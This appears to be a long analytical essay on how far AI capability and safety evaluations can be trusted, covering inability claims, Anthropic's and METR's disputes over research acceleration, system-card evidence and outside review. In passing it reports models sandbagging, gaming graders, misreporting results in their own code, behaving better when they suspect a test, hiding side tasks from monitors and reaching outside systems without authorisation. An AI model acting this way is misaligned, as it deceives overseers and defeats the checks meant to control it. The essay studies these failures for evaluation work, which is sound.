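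The calculation assumes that the safeguard works. If it prevented only half the harm, the threshold would roughly double. A model with a 7% chance of being dangerous would still warrant concern, because the developer could consider a stronger measure, such as delaying the release.

### How much evidence an inability claim needs

If skipping a needed safeguard is 20 times as bad as applying an unneeded one, a developer who wants to skip a safeguard must show that the probability of the dangerous ability is below 4.8%. Showing that the model probably lacks the ability is far too weak, and so is 90% confidence, which leaves a 10% chance that the model has it.

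Whether a failed test is enough evidence that a model lacks an ability depends on how likely the ability seemed beforehand and how often a capable model would fail anyway. The table shows the probability that a model has the ability despite failing. It applies the earlier model of slips and guesses to the whole evaluation and assumes that a model without the ability has a 5% chance of passing.

| Chance that a capable model fails | Ability 50% likely beforehand | Ability 20% likely beforehand |
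|---|---|---|
| 60% (weak elicitation) | 39% | 14% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| 3% | 3.1% | 0.8% |

With weak elicitation, a model's failure does not justify skipping the safeguard in either column. If the model was as likely as not to have the ability before the test, a failure justifies skipping the safeguard only if the evaluation detects more than 95% of capable models. That is a demanding standard for a new frontier model, which may well have abilities its predecessor lacked.

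Adding more tasks of the same kind may not help rule out an ability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one hidden fault, such as a broken tool or deliberate underperformance, would make a capable model fail every task. If the evaluator starts with a 50% probability that the model has the ability, even a thousand failures can't bring it below 9.1%. To lower it further, the evaluator needs evidence that addresses the fault itself, such as results after fine-tuning the model or with a second scaffold.

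Hidden faults of this kind are plausible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that the model does so on its own initiative, but it makes a clean transcript less reassuring. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its research thresholds was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published the kind of risk assessment required for a model that had. That is a reasonable response when the claim that a model lacks a capability is plausible but not well established.

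### Where the cost ratio comes from

Nobody knows whether the ratio is really 20. Suppose a disaster would cost $200 billion and a needless safeguard $500 million. If a missed ability always led to disaster, the ratio would be 400 and the developer should act at a probability of about 0.25%. If it led to disaster one time in 100, the ratio would be 4 and the threshold would be 20%. Both disaster rates are guesses, and the second gives a threshold 80 times as high as the first, so a figure as precise as 4.8% can mislead.

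The developer pays for delays and loses customers to competitors, while most victims of an attack would be people outside the company. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore give less weight to an attack, relative to a delay, than the public would, and will demand more proof of danger before it acts.

A developer who refuses to name a ratio still acts as if they had chosen one. If they think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and release it without safeguards, they are behaving as if a miss is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Writing the ratio down lets other people dispute it. It also separates the question of how bad each error is from the question of whether the model is dangerous, as Popham wanted, because changing *R* moves the threshold but doesn't change *p*. If the decision is the same at every ratio that the affected people find plausible,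 guessing the ratio does little harm. If the decision changes, more testing may help by moving *p* outside the range of disputed thresholds, but it can't determine what the ratio should be.

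## Building the argument for a safety-relevant claim

A developer who concludes that a model is probably not dangerous should show how the test results led to that conclusion, so that others can look for weak points. Michael Kane, who refined the argument-based account of validity, breaks such an argument into a chain of inferences from an observed performance to an action. The main inferences are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

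### The four inferences

The first three rows of the table are about a system that passes 80% of 500 coding tasks. The last row is about a developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards.

| Inference | Evidence it needs | A shortcut that would defeat it | Wording if the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: did the system earn the pass? | An audit of the grader; human checks of flagged and unflagged runs | Grader gaming, such as editing the tests | "The system satisfied the grader on 80% of the tasks" |
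| Generalisation: would similar tasks give the same result? | Repeated runs; new or disguised tasks of the same kind | Training contamination | "The system solved 80% of these tasks, some of which it may have seen" |
| Extrapolation: does the result hold in real use? | A map of what the tasks leave out; results from real work | Answer lookup, if real problems have no published answer | "The system solved 80% of a set of public, automatically graded tasks" |
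| Decision: does the result justify the action? | The cost of each error; evidence about what the action achieves | Cheating that the evaluator counts as failure, which makes a capable model look weak | "These results don't settle whether the model needs more safeguards" |

A shortcut can invalidate a later inference even when the earlier ones hold. Suppose a test allows web search and a system passes by finding published fixes. The system followed the rules, and it would probably do as well on other old bugs in public projects. But it may fail on a company's private code, so the extrapolation to that code isn't justified.

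Evidence for a later inference can't make up for a weak earlier one. If programmers confirm that the 500 tasks resemble their daily work, the system is no less likely to have memorised the fixes. A firm can sometimes avoid the problem by starting from different evidence. If it gives a coding system to a random subset of its engineers and they finish their work sooner than the rest, it has a reason to buy the system even if the benchmark is contaminated.

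Doubts also accumulate along the chain. If each of the four inferences has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has only a 66% chance of holding. The claim could be more likely than that, because it could still be true if the argument fails.

For an inability claim, the evaluator asks the same questions about failures. Did the model really fail, or did a faulty test reject a correct answer? Would it also fail on further attempts and similar tasks? Would it fail with the tools and budget of a determined attacker? The developer then has to decide whether the remaining doubt is small enough to justify leaving out a safeguard.

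### Anthropic's claim about automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a safety-relevant claim about automated AI research. The danger is that models could speed up the development of their successors until people can no longer check each new model properly. Anthropic rated this risk as low. According to Webull, an investing platform, it also stated that its models did not meet its threshold for additional safeguards. AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research, but the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace.

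The first claim is that the models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by automating research. The second is that they have not crossed Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research, as revised since its previous Risk Report. A model can cross such a threshold long before it can do research without people, so evidence that it cannot replace researchers supports only the claim about catastrophe.

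In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's previous report for neglecting this difference. The report, from February, had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but METR objected that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. METR also found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the response options were coarse and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

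METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had better evidence than Anthropic's report provided: its own tests, and the lack of public reports since the model's release that it had automated any important field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

By August, Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests were saturating, so the company lowered its confidence in its assessment. Saturation weakens the first step of an argument that a model can't do something, because a model that passes nearly every test provides few failures as evidence. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on estimates of how much its models helped its staff.

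One public sign of that help was the amount of code Anthropic's engineers produced. *When AI builds itself* reports that each produced eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to that figure. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every model, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

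A simpler calculation shows that a modest change in the assumed share of time researchers spent coding can move the estimated speed-up across a threshold of two. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the same work takes 56% as long as before, a speed-up of 1.8. If coding used to take 60% of the time, the speed-up is 2.1.

### Where Anthropic and METR part

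METR reviewed the August claim in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a private version of the report, which METR had read, was less definite than the public one. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate the speed-up behind one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more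 informative than "less than two".

Anthropic and METR therefore had nearly the same number, but they disagreed about how to extrapolate from Anthropic's indicators to the speed of its research as a whole. Anthropic expected the true acceleration to be somewhat lower than the indicators implied and concluded that it was below the threshold. METR did not think the evidence could rule out an acceleration above the threshold.

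METR has the better case, because an estimate just below a threshold is weak evidence that the threshold has not been crossed. If the 95% range around 1.97 ran from about 1.5 to 2.6, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. If Anthropic had good reasons to lower the estimate to 1.8, with the same relative uncertainty, the chance would still be 23%. The estimate would have to be about 1.6 for the chance to fall below 5%. This range is invented, but the real uncertainty is unlikely to be much smaller.

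The same uncertainty matters much less for the claim about catastrophe. An early-warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger arises, so an acceleration of 2.1 would hardly be more dangerous than one of 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Some Anthropic researchers did describe early signs that such contributions could come soon.

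Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She based this on the text of Anthropic's policy and METR's later study of the company. That study describes the company in October, so it is weaker evidence about the models of mid-July.

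An August claim supported by the evidence might have read: "AI is making our research roughly twice as fast, and we cannot rule out that we have crossed our early-warning threshold. We still consider the risk of catastrophe low, because people do the most important parts of the work." Readers could then have judged the claims about the threshold and the risk separately, and Anthropic would have had to explain what it would do while it was unsure whether it had crossed the threshold.

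### Evidence from inside the company

The later study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), includes evidence that no benchmark can provide. METR spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that doubted an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain, had called for something similar. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a third party should ideally interview or survey the company's staff.

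Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR subjectively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The interviews help to explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Interviews can reveal a rival explanation that a rising score would not, and METR could compare what people told it with figures on staff numbers and computation. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

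People's estimates of their own productivity are much less reliable. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff put the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The estimates also depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In a survey from earlier in the year, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools, but a gain of only 1.4 to two times in the value of their work (METR, 2026). An engineer may also save hours on a program that then waits a week for a training run, so even an accurate estimate of personal speed can overstate how much faster the company makes progress.

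METR's headline figure depends more on benchmarks than the interviews might suggest. Its main quantitative support is the 1.9-fold acceleration mentioned earlier, which METR calculated from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted about equally well.

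Shortcuts affect this estimate only if their share of the yearly gain has changed. If they account for a fifth of the gain in both periods, the ratio between the periods stays the same. Suppose instead that the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, and that new forms of cheating account for four of those 19 points. The real acceleration is then 1.5 times, not 1.9. Since cheating has become more common in some newer models, an evaluator should check how much it contributes before treating the whole increase as progress.

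The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Scores for newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible. But the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

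It is tempting to compare METR's figure of two directly with Anthropic's threshold, but the two numbers have different baselines. Anthropic compared its research speed with what it would be without AI. METR compared the rate of improvement with that of an earlier period, when staff already had some help from AI. METR's figures can be converted roughly:

- Rate in the earlier period = 1
- Rate in October = 2, an increase of 1
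- Part of the increase due to AI = 80%, or 0.8
- Rate without the extra help from AI = 2 − 0.8 = 1.2
- Speed-up from the extra help = 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

If AI had already made research 1.2 times as fast in the earlier period, the total speed-up would be 1.7 × 1.2, or about two. If it had made almost no difference then, the total would stay near 1.7. For the rates of 1.3 and three that METR also considered possible, the extra speed-up would be about 1.2 and 2.1, respectively. METR's October findings alone therefore do not establish whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of two.

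People also broaden the claim as they repeat it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's conclusion was about well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. Omitting "on well-specified tasks" extends the finding to other work, which METR was careful not to do.

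METR thinks that even Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but the model could still speed it up a lot. Ten researchers who each work twice as fast may get about as much done as 20 used to, even if the model could not replace any of them.

### Tests of independent research

Evaluators need tests of open-ended research to find out what models can do without researchers directing them. One method is to give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and have the paper's authors grade the result. The agent cannot remember the answer or look it up, and the graders know the subject well.

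Researchers have tried this with two unpublished papers, giving agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but engineering is only part of research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases the conclusion in its title on two case studies, which are too few to show how often agents would succeed on other questions.

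Evidence of this kind is relevant to whether models can do research alone, but it has little bearing on whether AI had doubled Anthropic's research speed. The company's researchers can choose the idea themselves and have a model write the code, so an agent that is poor at open-ended research could still save them a lot of time.

A model can also do poorly on such a test for reasons other than a lack of ability. Many skilled researchers might fail to answer the same question with the same time and budget, so it would be fairer to compare the model with a group of them attempting it. The researchers who wrote the paper might also mark down a sound approach because it differs from their own. And companies may be using stronger models internally, so a test of public models can't set an upper limit on how capable those companies' best models are.

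The opposite error can occur at the scoring step. If an agent overstates its results, an evaluator who grades the write-up without checking the experiments will overrate the work. Researchers at a company could likewise accept an agent's account of an experiment, count a failed idea as progress, and overestimate how much the agent helps them. Someone therefore has to rerun a sample of the experiments before agents' reports can be used as evidence of faster research.

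### Falling back on other tests and the trend

Evaluators sometimes have to reach a conclusion even when a measurement fails. After cheating spoiled its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Relying on other evidence is sound if that evidence does not share the fault that spoiled the original measurement. A benchmark with a well-isolated grader, or one whose passing results people have checked by hand, could have provided a reasonable estimate of Sol's ability even though the time-horizon tasks could not. It also helps if the question does not need a precise answer. Evidence too rough to distinguish an 11-hour time horizon from a 40-hour one may still be enough to show that a model cannot run a research laboratory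 by itself.

An argument about a model's capability can become circular if it replaces a flawed benchmark score with scores from benchmarks that share the flaw. Suppose an evaluator discards one score because the model exploited the grader, then concludes that the model is very capable because it scored well on five other benchmarks with similar graders. The five scores are consistent, but they may all measure the same skill at exploiting graders.

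METR argued that Sol was not far ahead of other models. If undetected cheating had raised Sol's scores on the other benchmarks, this argument would be stronger, because Sol's honest scores would be even lower. Errors that could hide a lead would weaken it. Benchmarks that count cheating as failure could hide a lead, and so could saturated benchmarks.

The trend has a different weakness, which is that it is a forecast from earlier models and contains no information about the new one. Suppose the trend suggests a 5% chance that the next model will be far more capable than expected. If the test then fails in a way that is equally likely for any model, the chance is still 5%. But if a far more capable model would be twice as likely to find the loopholes that ruined the test, the failure raises the chance to about 9.5%. An evaluator who returns to the trend would still put it at 5%.

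The trend is most useful when the developer built the new model with similar methods and at a similar scale to its predecessors, and when the decision would be the same even if the model were somewhat ahead of the forecast. It is least useful for detecting a sudden jump, which is often the purpose of a safety evaluation. An evaluator who relies on the trend after a failed measurement should write something like "we have no reason to think this model departs from the trend, but we could not measure whether it does".

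A steady trend is also no reassurance when the claim is about acceleration. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model's effect on internal research as in line with current trends. If the trend is getting steeper, a model can be in line with it and still cross the threshold. Suppose AI makes a company's research 1.4 times as fast in January and the speed-up grows by 5% a month. The speed-up will pass a factor of two in the eighth month without any model departing from the trend.

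## Judging the validity evidence that AI companies publish

A developer that claims a new model is below a threshold holds most of the evidence. Outsiders have to judge the claim from system cards, product pages and reports by any evaluators the company has given access. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, has more than 200 pages. Even a document that long can omit figures readers need, such as how many runs involved cheating.

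Companies publish test results mainly to advertise what a model can do, through headline benchmarks, or to support a safety decision, usually by backing a claim that the model can't do something dangerous.

The table's headline column covers Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the model released in November, which refers readers to the system card for its methods. The threshold column draws on safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. "Numbers" means a published figure, "described" means an explanation without one, and "not found" means the product page has nothing on the subject.

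| Kind of evidence | Headline scores | Safety thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the ability | Described: labels such as "knowledge work" | Described: for example, replacing rare experts in weapons work |
| Contamination checks | Not found | Numbers: OpenAI's hacking test with 20 newly disclosed flaws |
| Access to tools and the web | Described: labels such as "with tools" | Numbers: four incidents in Anthropic's supposedly offline tests |
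| Cheating rates and scoring | Not found | Numbers: METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Elicitation | Described: highest effort setting unless noted | Described: maximum effort at OpenAI; versions without safeguards at Anthropic |
| Evaluation awareness | Not found | Numbers: 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 |
| Uncertainty | Not found | Described: Anthropic's "some uncertainty" about a weapons threshold |
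| Comparison with real use | Numbers: 41.3% on an index of freelance projects | Numbers: a simulation on OpenAI's internal coding tasks |
| Outside replication | Not found | Described: METR's small sets of tests |

Anthropic may have run the checks that are missing from the headline column, and it has described some of them in system cards. But many customers will see only the product page.

### Headline scores on unequal terms

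Anthropic's product page compares Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon and two other Claude models on 14 benchmarks. Figures in the same row don't always come from the same test. On the hacking benchmark CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but according to a footnote, each company's score comes from its own set of tasks. Mythos's higher score may therefore reflect better hacking ability or easier tasks.

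The models also ran at different effort settings, which affect how long they reason. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at extra-high effort, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium effort. Some of that eight-point gap could disappear if both ran at the same setting. Gemini has no score on seven of the 14 benchmarks, so counting each model's wins would be misleading. It sometimes leads where it has a score, as on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows (53.9% against 51.4%).

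Even the ranking of Anthropic's own models depends on the scoring rule. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, scores models with a rubric and with an Elo rating, which comes from comparing pairs of answers. Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 on the rubric, 66.1% to 61.2%, but has the lower Elo rating, 1785 to 1800. A difference of 15 Elo points means judges would prefer Opus's work about 52% of the time. A reader can't tell whether that preference is real without a margin of error.

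Most rows give Fable 5's score with its safeguards on, but the hacking and protein-design rows give Mythos 5's, which reflects performance that ordinary customers won't get. The labels can also be wrong. Two days after publishing its June card for the two models, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had labelled Fable as Mythos.

The published evidence about leaks also varies from card to card. An earlier Claude card had a section of about four pages on decontamination. The 5.1 card's table of contents lists no such section, though it lists an appendix of websites that Anthropic blocked during Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic may still have checked for leaks, and many of the benchmarks in the 5.1 card are newer, so their answers have had less time to spread. But the model's knowledge extends to June 2026, so its training data could include anything published before then.

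Companies also advertise single achievements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The answer to an unsolved problem cannot have leaked, and software that checks formal proofs is much harder to fool than an ordinary grader. These achievements are therefore strong evidence that the system can do such work at least once. To judge how reliably it can do so, readers would need to know how many other problems it attempted and how much people helped.

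### Evidence behind the safety thresholds

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and later that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

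*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise behind the later decision. Participants had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on a problem about either rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In one group 14 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in that time without the model, as did 13 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

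The low feasibility scores are good evidence that the model can't yet replace an expert. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic doesn't say clearly what result would have triggered the threshold. Without a figure set in advance, the company could explain away a score of 5 or 6 too. The 15 days are an estimate, not a measurement of a team working without the model. The teams also had operational problems that may have come from the software around the model, so the exercise may not have shown the model's best performance.

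The 5.1 card includes a test of running influence campaigns, on which a version of the model without refusals scored in the dangerous range associated with Anthropic's second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both are sound reasons to doubt the test's validity, but at least the second would apply equally to a low score. A company that raises such doubts only after a high score is choosing its evidence. Companies can avoid this by writing down beforehand what a test can and cannot establish.

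OpenAI matches its settings to the claim more explicitly. Its August update to GPT-5.6 says that OpenAI tests safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and capabilities at maximum effort, to get an upper bound. The division is sensible, but "upper bound" is too strong. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, and more effort doesn't always help. On Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business, Fable 5 did better at high effort than at maximum, according to Anthropic's June corrections.

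OpenAI reported that all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, were at the High level for hacking and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for AI self-improvement. The evidence for newer models is spread across several documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber, an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and, under the card for GPT-6 Astra, an addendum that covers GPT-6.1 Terra. A claim about "GPT-6" could refer to any of several models with different abilities and safeguards.

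OpenAI also compared models in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees' work, and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The tasks are realistic and the sample is large, but the flag counts can show that Astra misbehaved about half as often only if the monitor is equally good at catching misbehaviour in both models.

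### When the test conditions were not as described

A published description of a test can be wrong without anyone intending to mislead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during hacking evaluations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the open internet because of a configuration error.

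Anthropic found the first three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while assembling material for METR. One of them contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

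Any score from those tests came from conditions that differed from the ones in the evaluator's records. Anthropic did not know this, and a reader of a system card could not have known it. The episode also supports outside review, because preparing the transcripts for METR exposed a gap in the company's own search before METR had analysed anything.

### Evaluation awareness without its effect

Anthropic publishes both a count of the runs in which a model mentions being tested and scores for whether awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. For its behavioural audits, an AI investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness appears to have influenced something the model did. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for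 Opus 5.

These figures are unusually detailed, but the blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers hardly any estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Suspecting a test might have made the model behave better, or it might only have changed some harmless choice.

Suppose a hypothetical audit finds misconduct in 2% of transcripts, all of them among the 57% in which the model's awareness of being tested had no influence. If the model would have misbehaved equally often in the other 43% without that awareness, the true rate is 2/0.57, or about 3.5%. But the rate could be higher, because suspicion may be most common in the scenarios that tempt a model most. If the model would have misbehaved in all of the other 43%, the true rate is 2% + 43%, or 45%. Neither extreme is likely to be right, and only an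 experiment that changes whether the model believes it is being tested can narrow the range.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tested models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

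The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. The findings are still direct evidence that Fable 5.2 can cheat much less when it believes someone is measuring its conduct. They may understate the effect, because the model could have suspected a test in some runs without the added line.

Fable 5.2 also seemed to cheat very little on a wider set of tasks, and peralice at first thought the few flagged runs were grader errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, which made its solutions look legitimate. A company that reports a low cheating rate should therefore say whether its reviewers checked what the code did or relied on the model's summary.

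### What outside evaluators received

METR has produced the best-documented outside evidence about recent Claude models. For Mythos 5.1, METR had 10 business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible, as well as the 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and interview described earlier.

However, visible reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected.

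Anthropic says in the 5.1 card that outside testers may receive a version of the model with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself.

METR can learn a great deal about the model from the 212 scores, but Anthropic made the measurements. If the company's scaffold was weak or its grader had a loophole, the resulting error would carry over into METR's assessment. In the card's summary, Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment that research-automation risk was low. Since METR based its conclusion mainly on information from Anthropic, a reader should not count the two assessments as separate pieces of evidence. Only METR's own tests and its judgement of the material are independent.

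Outside testers may not have had the version that customers get either. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, and training in between could have made it more capable or changed its behavior.

METR was not paid for these evaluations, so it had no fee to lose by criticising the model, but it depends on companies for access to their next models. METR drafted each summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. This procedure lets a company correct mistakes and remove confidential information, but also negotiate over emphasis, and readers see only the final text.

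METR has stated limits on what its work can support. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR notes that it was collecting evidence about research abilities and did not intend to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on one of its models before publication, and the redactions included details of the assurance checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

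That defence is fair, but it holds only if nobody treats the report as formal oversight. A formal overseer doesn't need the company's approval to publish. A regulator who relied on a METR summary to decide whether a company had met its obligations would be using it for a purpose METR had ruled out.

METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by undermining human control. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also found that several of the supporting claims were weak and that Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misconduct. METR published reviews of both the original report and a revised version, and recommended the review of the original, which shows what METR objected to before Anthropic revised the report.

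METR was confident partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is legitimate evidence about the risk, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it can't justify that decision.

A company can also decline outside testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to the Financial Times, this caused concern within the British government. The card for Mythos 5.2 does include a section on AISI's testing. As long as access is voluntary, a model may have no critical outside report only because outsiders were not allowed to test it.

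Developers that publish a model's weights, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have done, give up some of that control. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities, examine its internal activity or test whether it recognises the order of a benchmark's questions. The company can't withdraw permission or quietly change the version. But weights don't come with the training data, so outsiders can't search it for leaked answers. They also can't check how the company ran its published tests.

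### Confidentiality and checkable evidence

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Publishing test questions would contaminate them. A detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone repeat the work, and a list of the attacks a monitor misses would show people how to evade it. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and competitors could train models on long extracts of a model's reasoning.

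Companies' reasons for secrecy don't justify much of what is missing from headline results. Without revealing any test questions, a company could publish the number of tasks, the number of attempts, the confidence interval, the budget per task and the score under each rule for counting cheated runs. It has already collected most of this information to calculate the score. Readers can fairly treat the absence of these figures as a weakness in the evidence, even if the company has good reasons to keep other information secret.

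When evidence has to stay private, the next best option is for an outsider to read it and report which conclusions depend on it. In Anthropic's 2025 pilot of this approach, METR had access to the unredacted risk report, a draft critique of it by one of Anthropic's internal teams, written answers, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark every place where the private material had influenced its conclusions. Readers still can't check that material, but they can see how much of the argument would remain without it.

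This works only if the reviewer may say when a redaction changes a report's meaning. Anthropic left an estimate out of the public version of its August report on automated research. The estimate affected how close readers would think the company was to its threshold, and it contained no instructions for making a weapon. A reviewer should be free to publish a sentence such as "the hidden evidence makes this claim less certain than it appears", even if the evidence stays hidden.

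### Questions to put to a reported score

A reader can test any published result with eight questions:

1. What does the company claim the score shows, and what result would have counted against that claim?
2. Which version of the model produced it, with what safeguards, tools, effort and budget?
3. Could the model have seen the answers in training or found them during the test?
4. How did the evaluator look for cheating, how much was there, and how did it change the score?
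5. Who or what graded the answers, and how often does that grader make mistakes?
6. How large is the margin of error, and did the competing models face the same conditions?
7. Which parts of the real job does the test leave out, and could the model have done better than its score?
8. Who outside the company checked the result, what could they see, and who could edit their report?

Anthropic's November product page reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, under the label "multidisciplinary reasoning". The label is broader than the evidence. The exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions with known answers, so the score most directly supports the claim that the system can answer questions of that kind.

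The score also measures the whole product, not only the model, because Fable was tested with its safeguards on. These send some questions about biology and hacking to older Opus models. If that happened during the exam, Opus gave some of the answers, and the score may understate what the new model knows. The effect may be small. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, scored 75.3%.

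The questions are public, so the model may have seen answers in training, which blocking websites during the test can't prevent. A score without tools would help show how much the system depends on search. For Claude Mythos Preview, a summary of its system card, titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Most of that model's score therefore didn't require the web, though it could have come partly from memorized answers.

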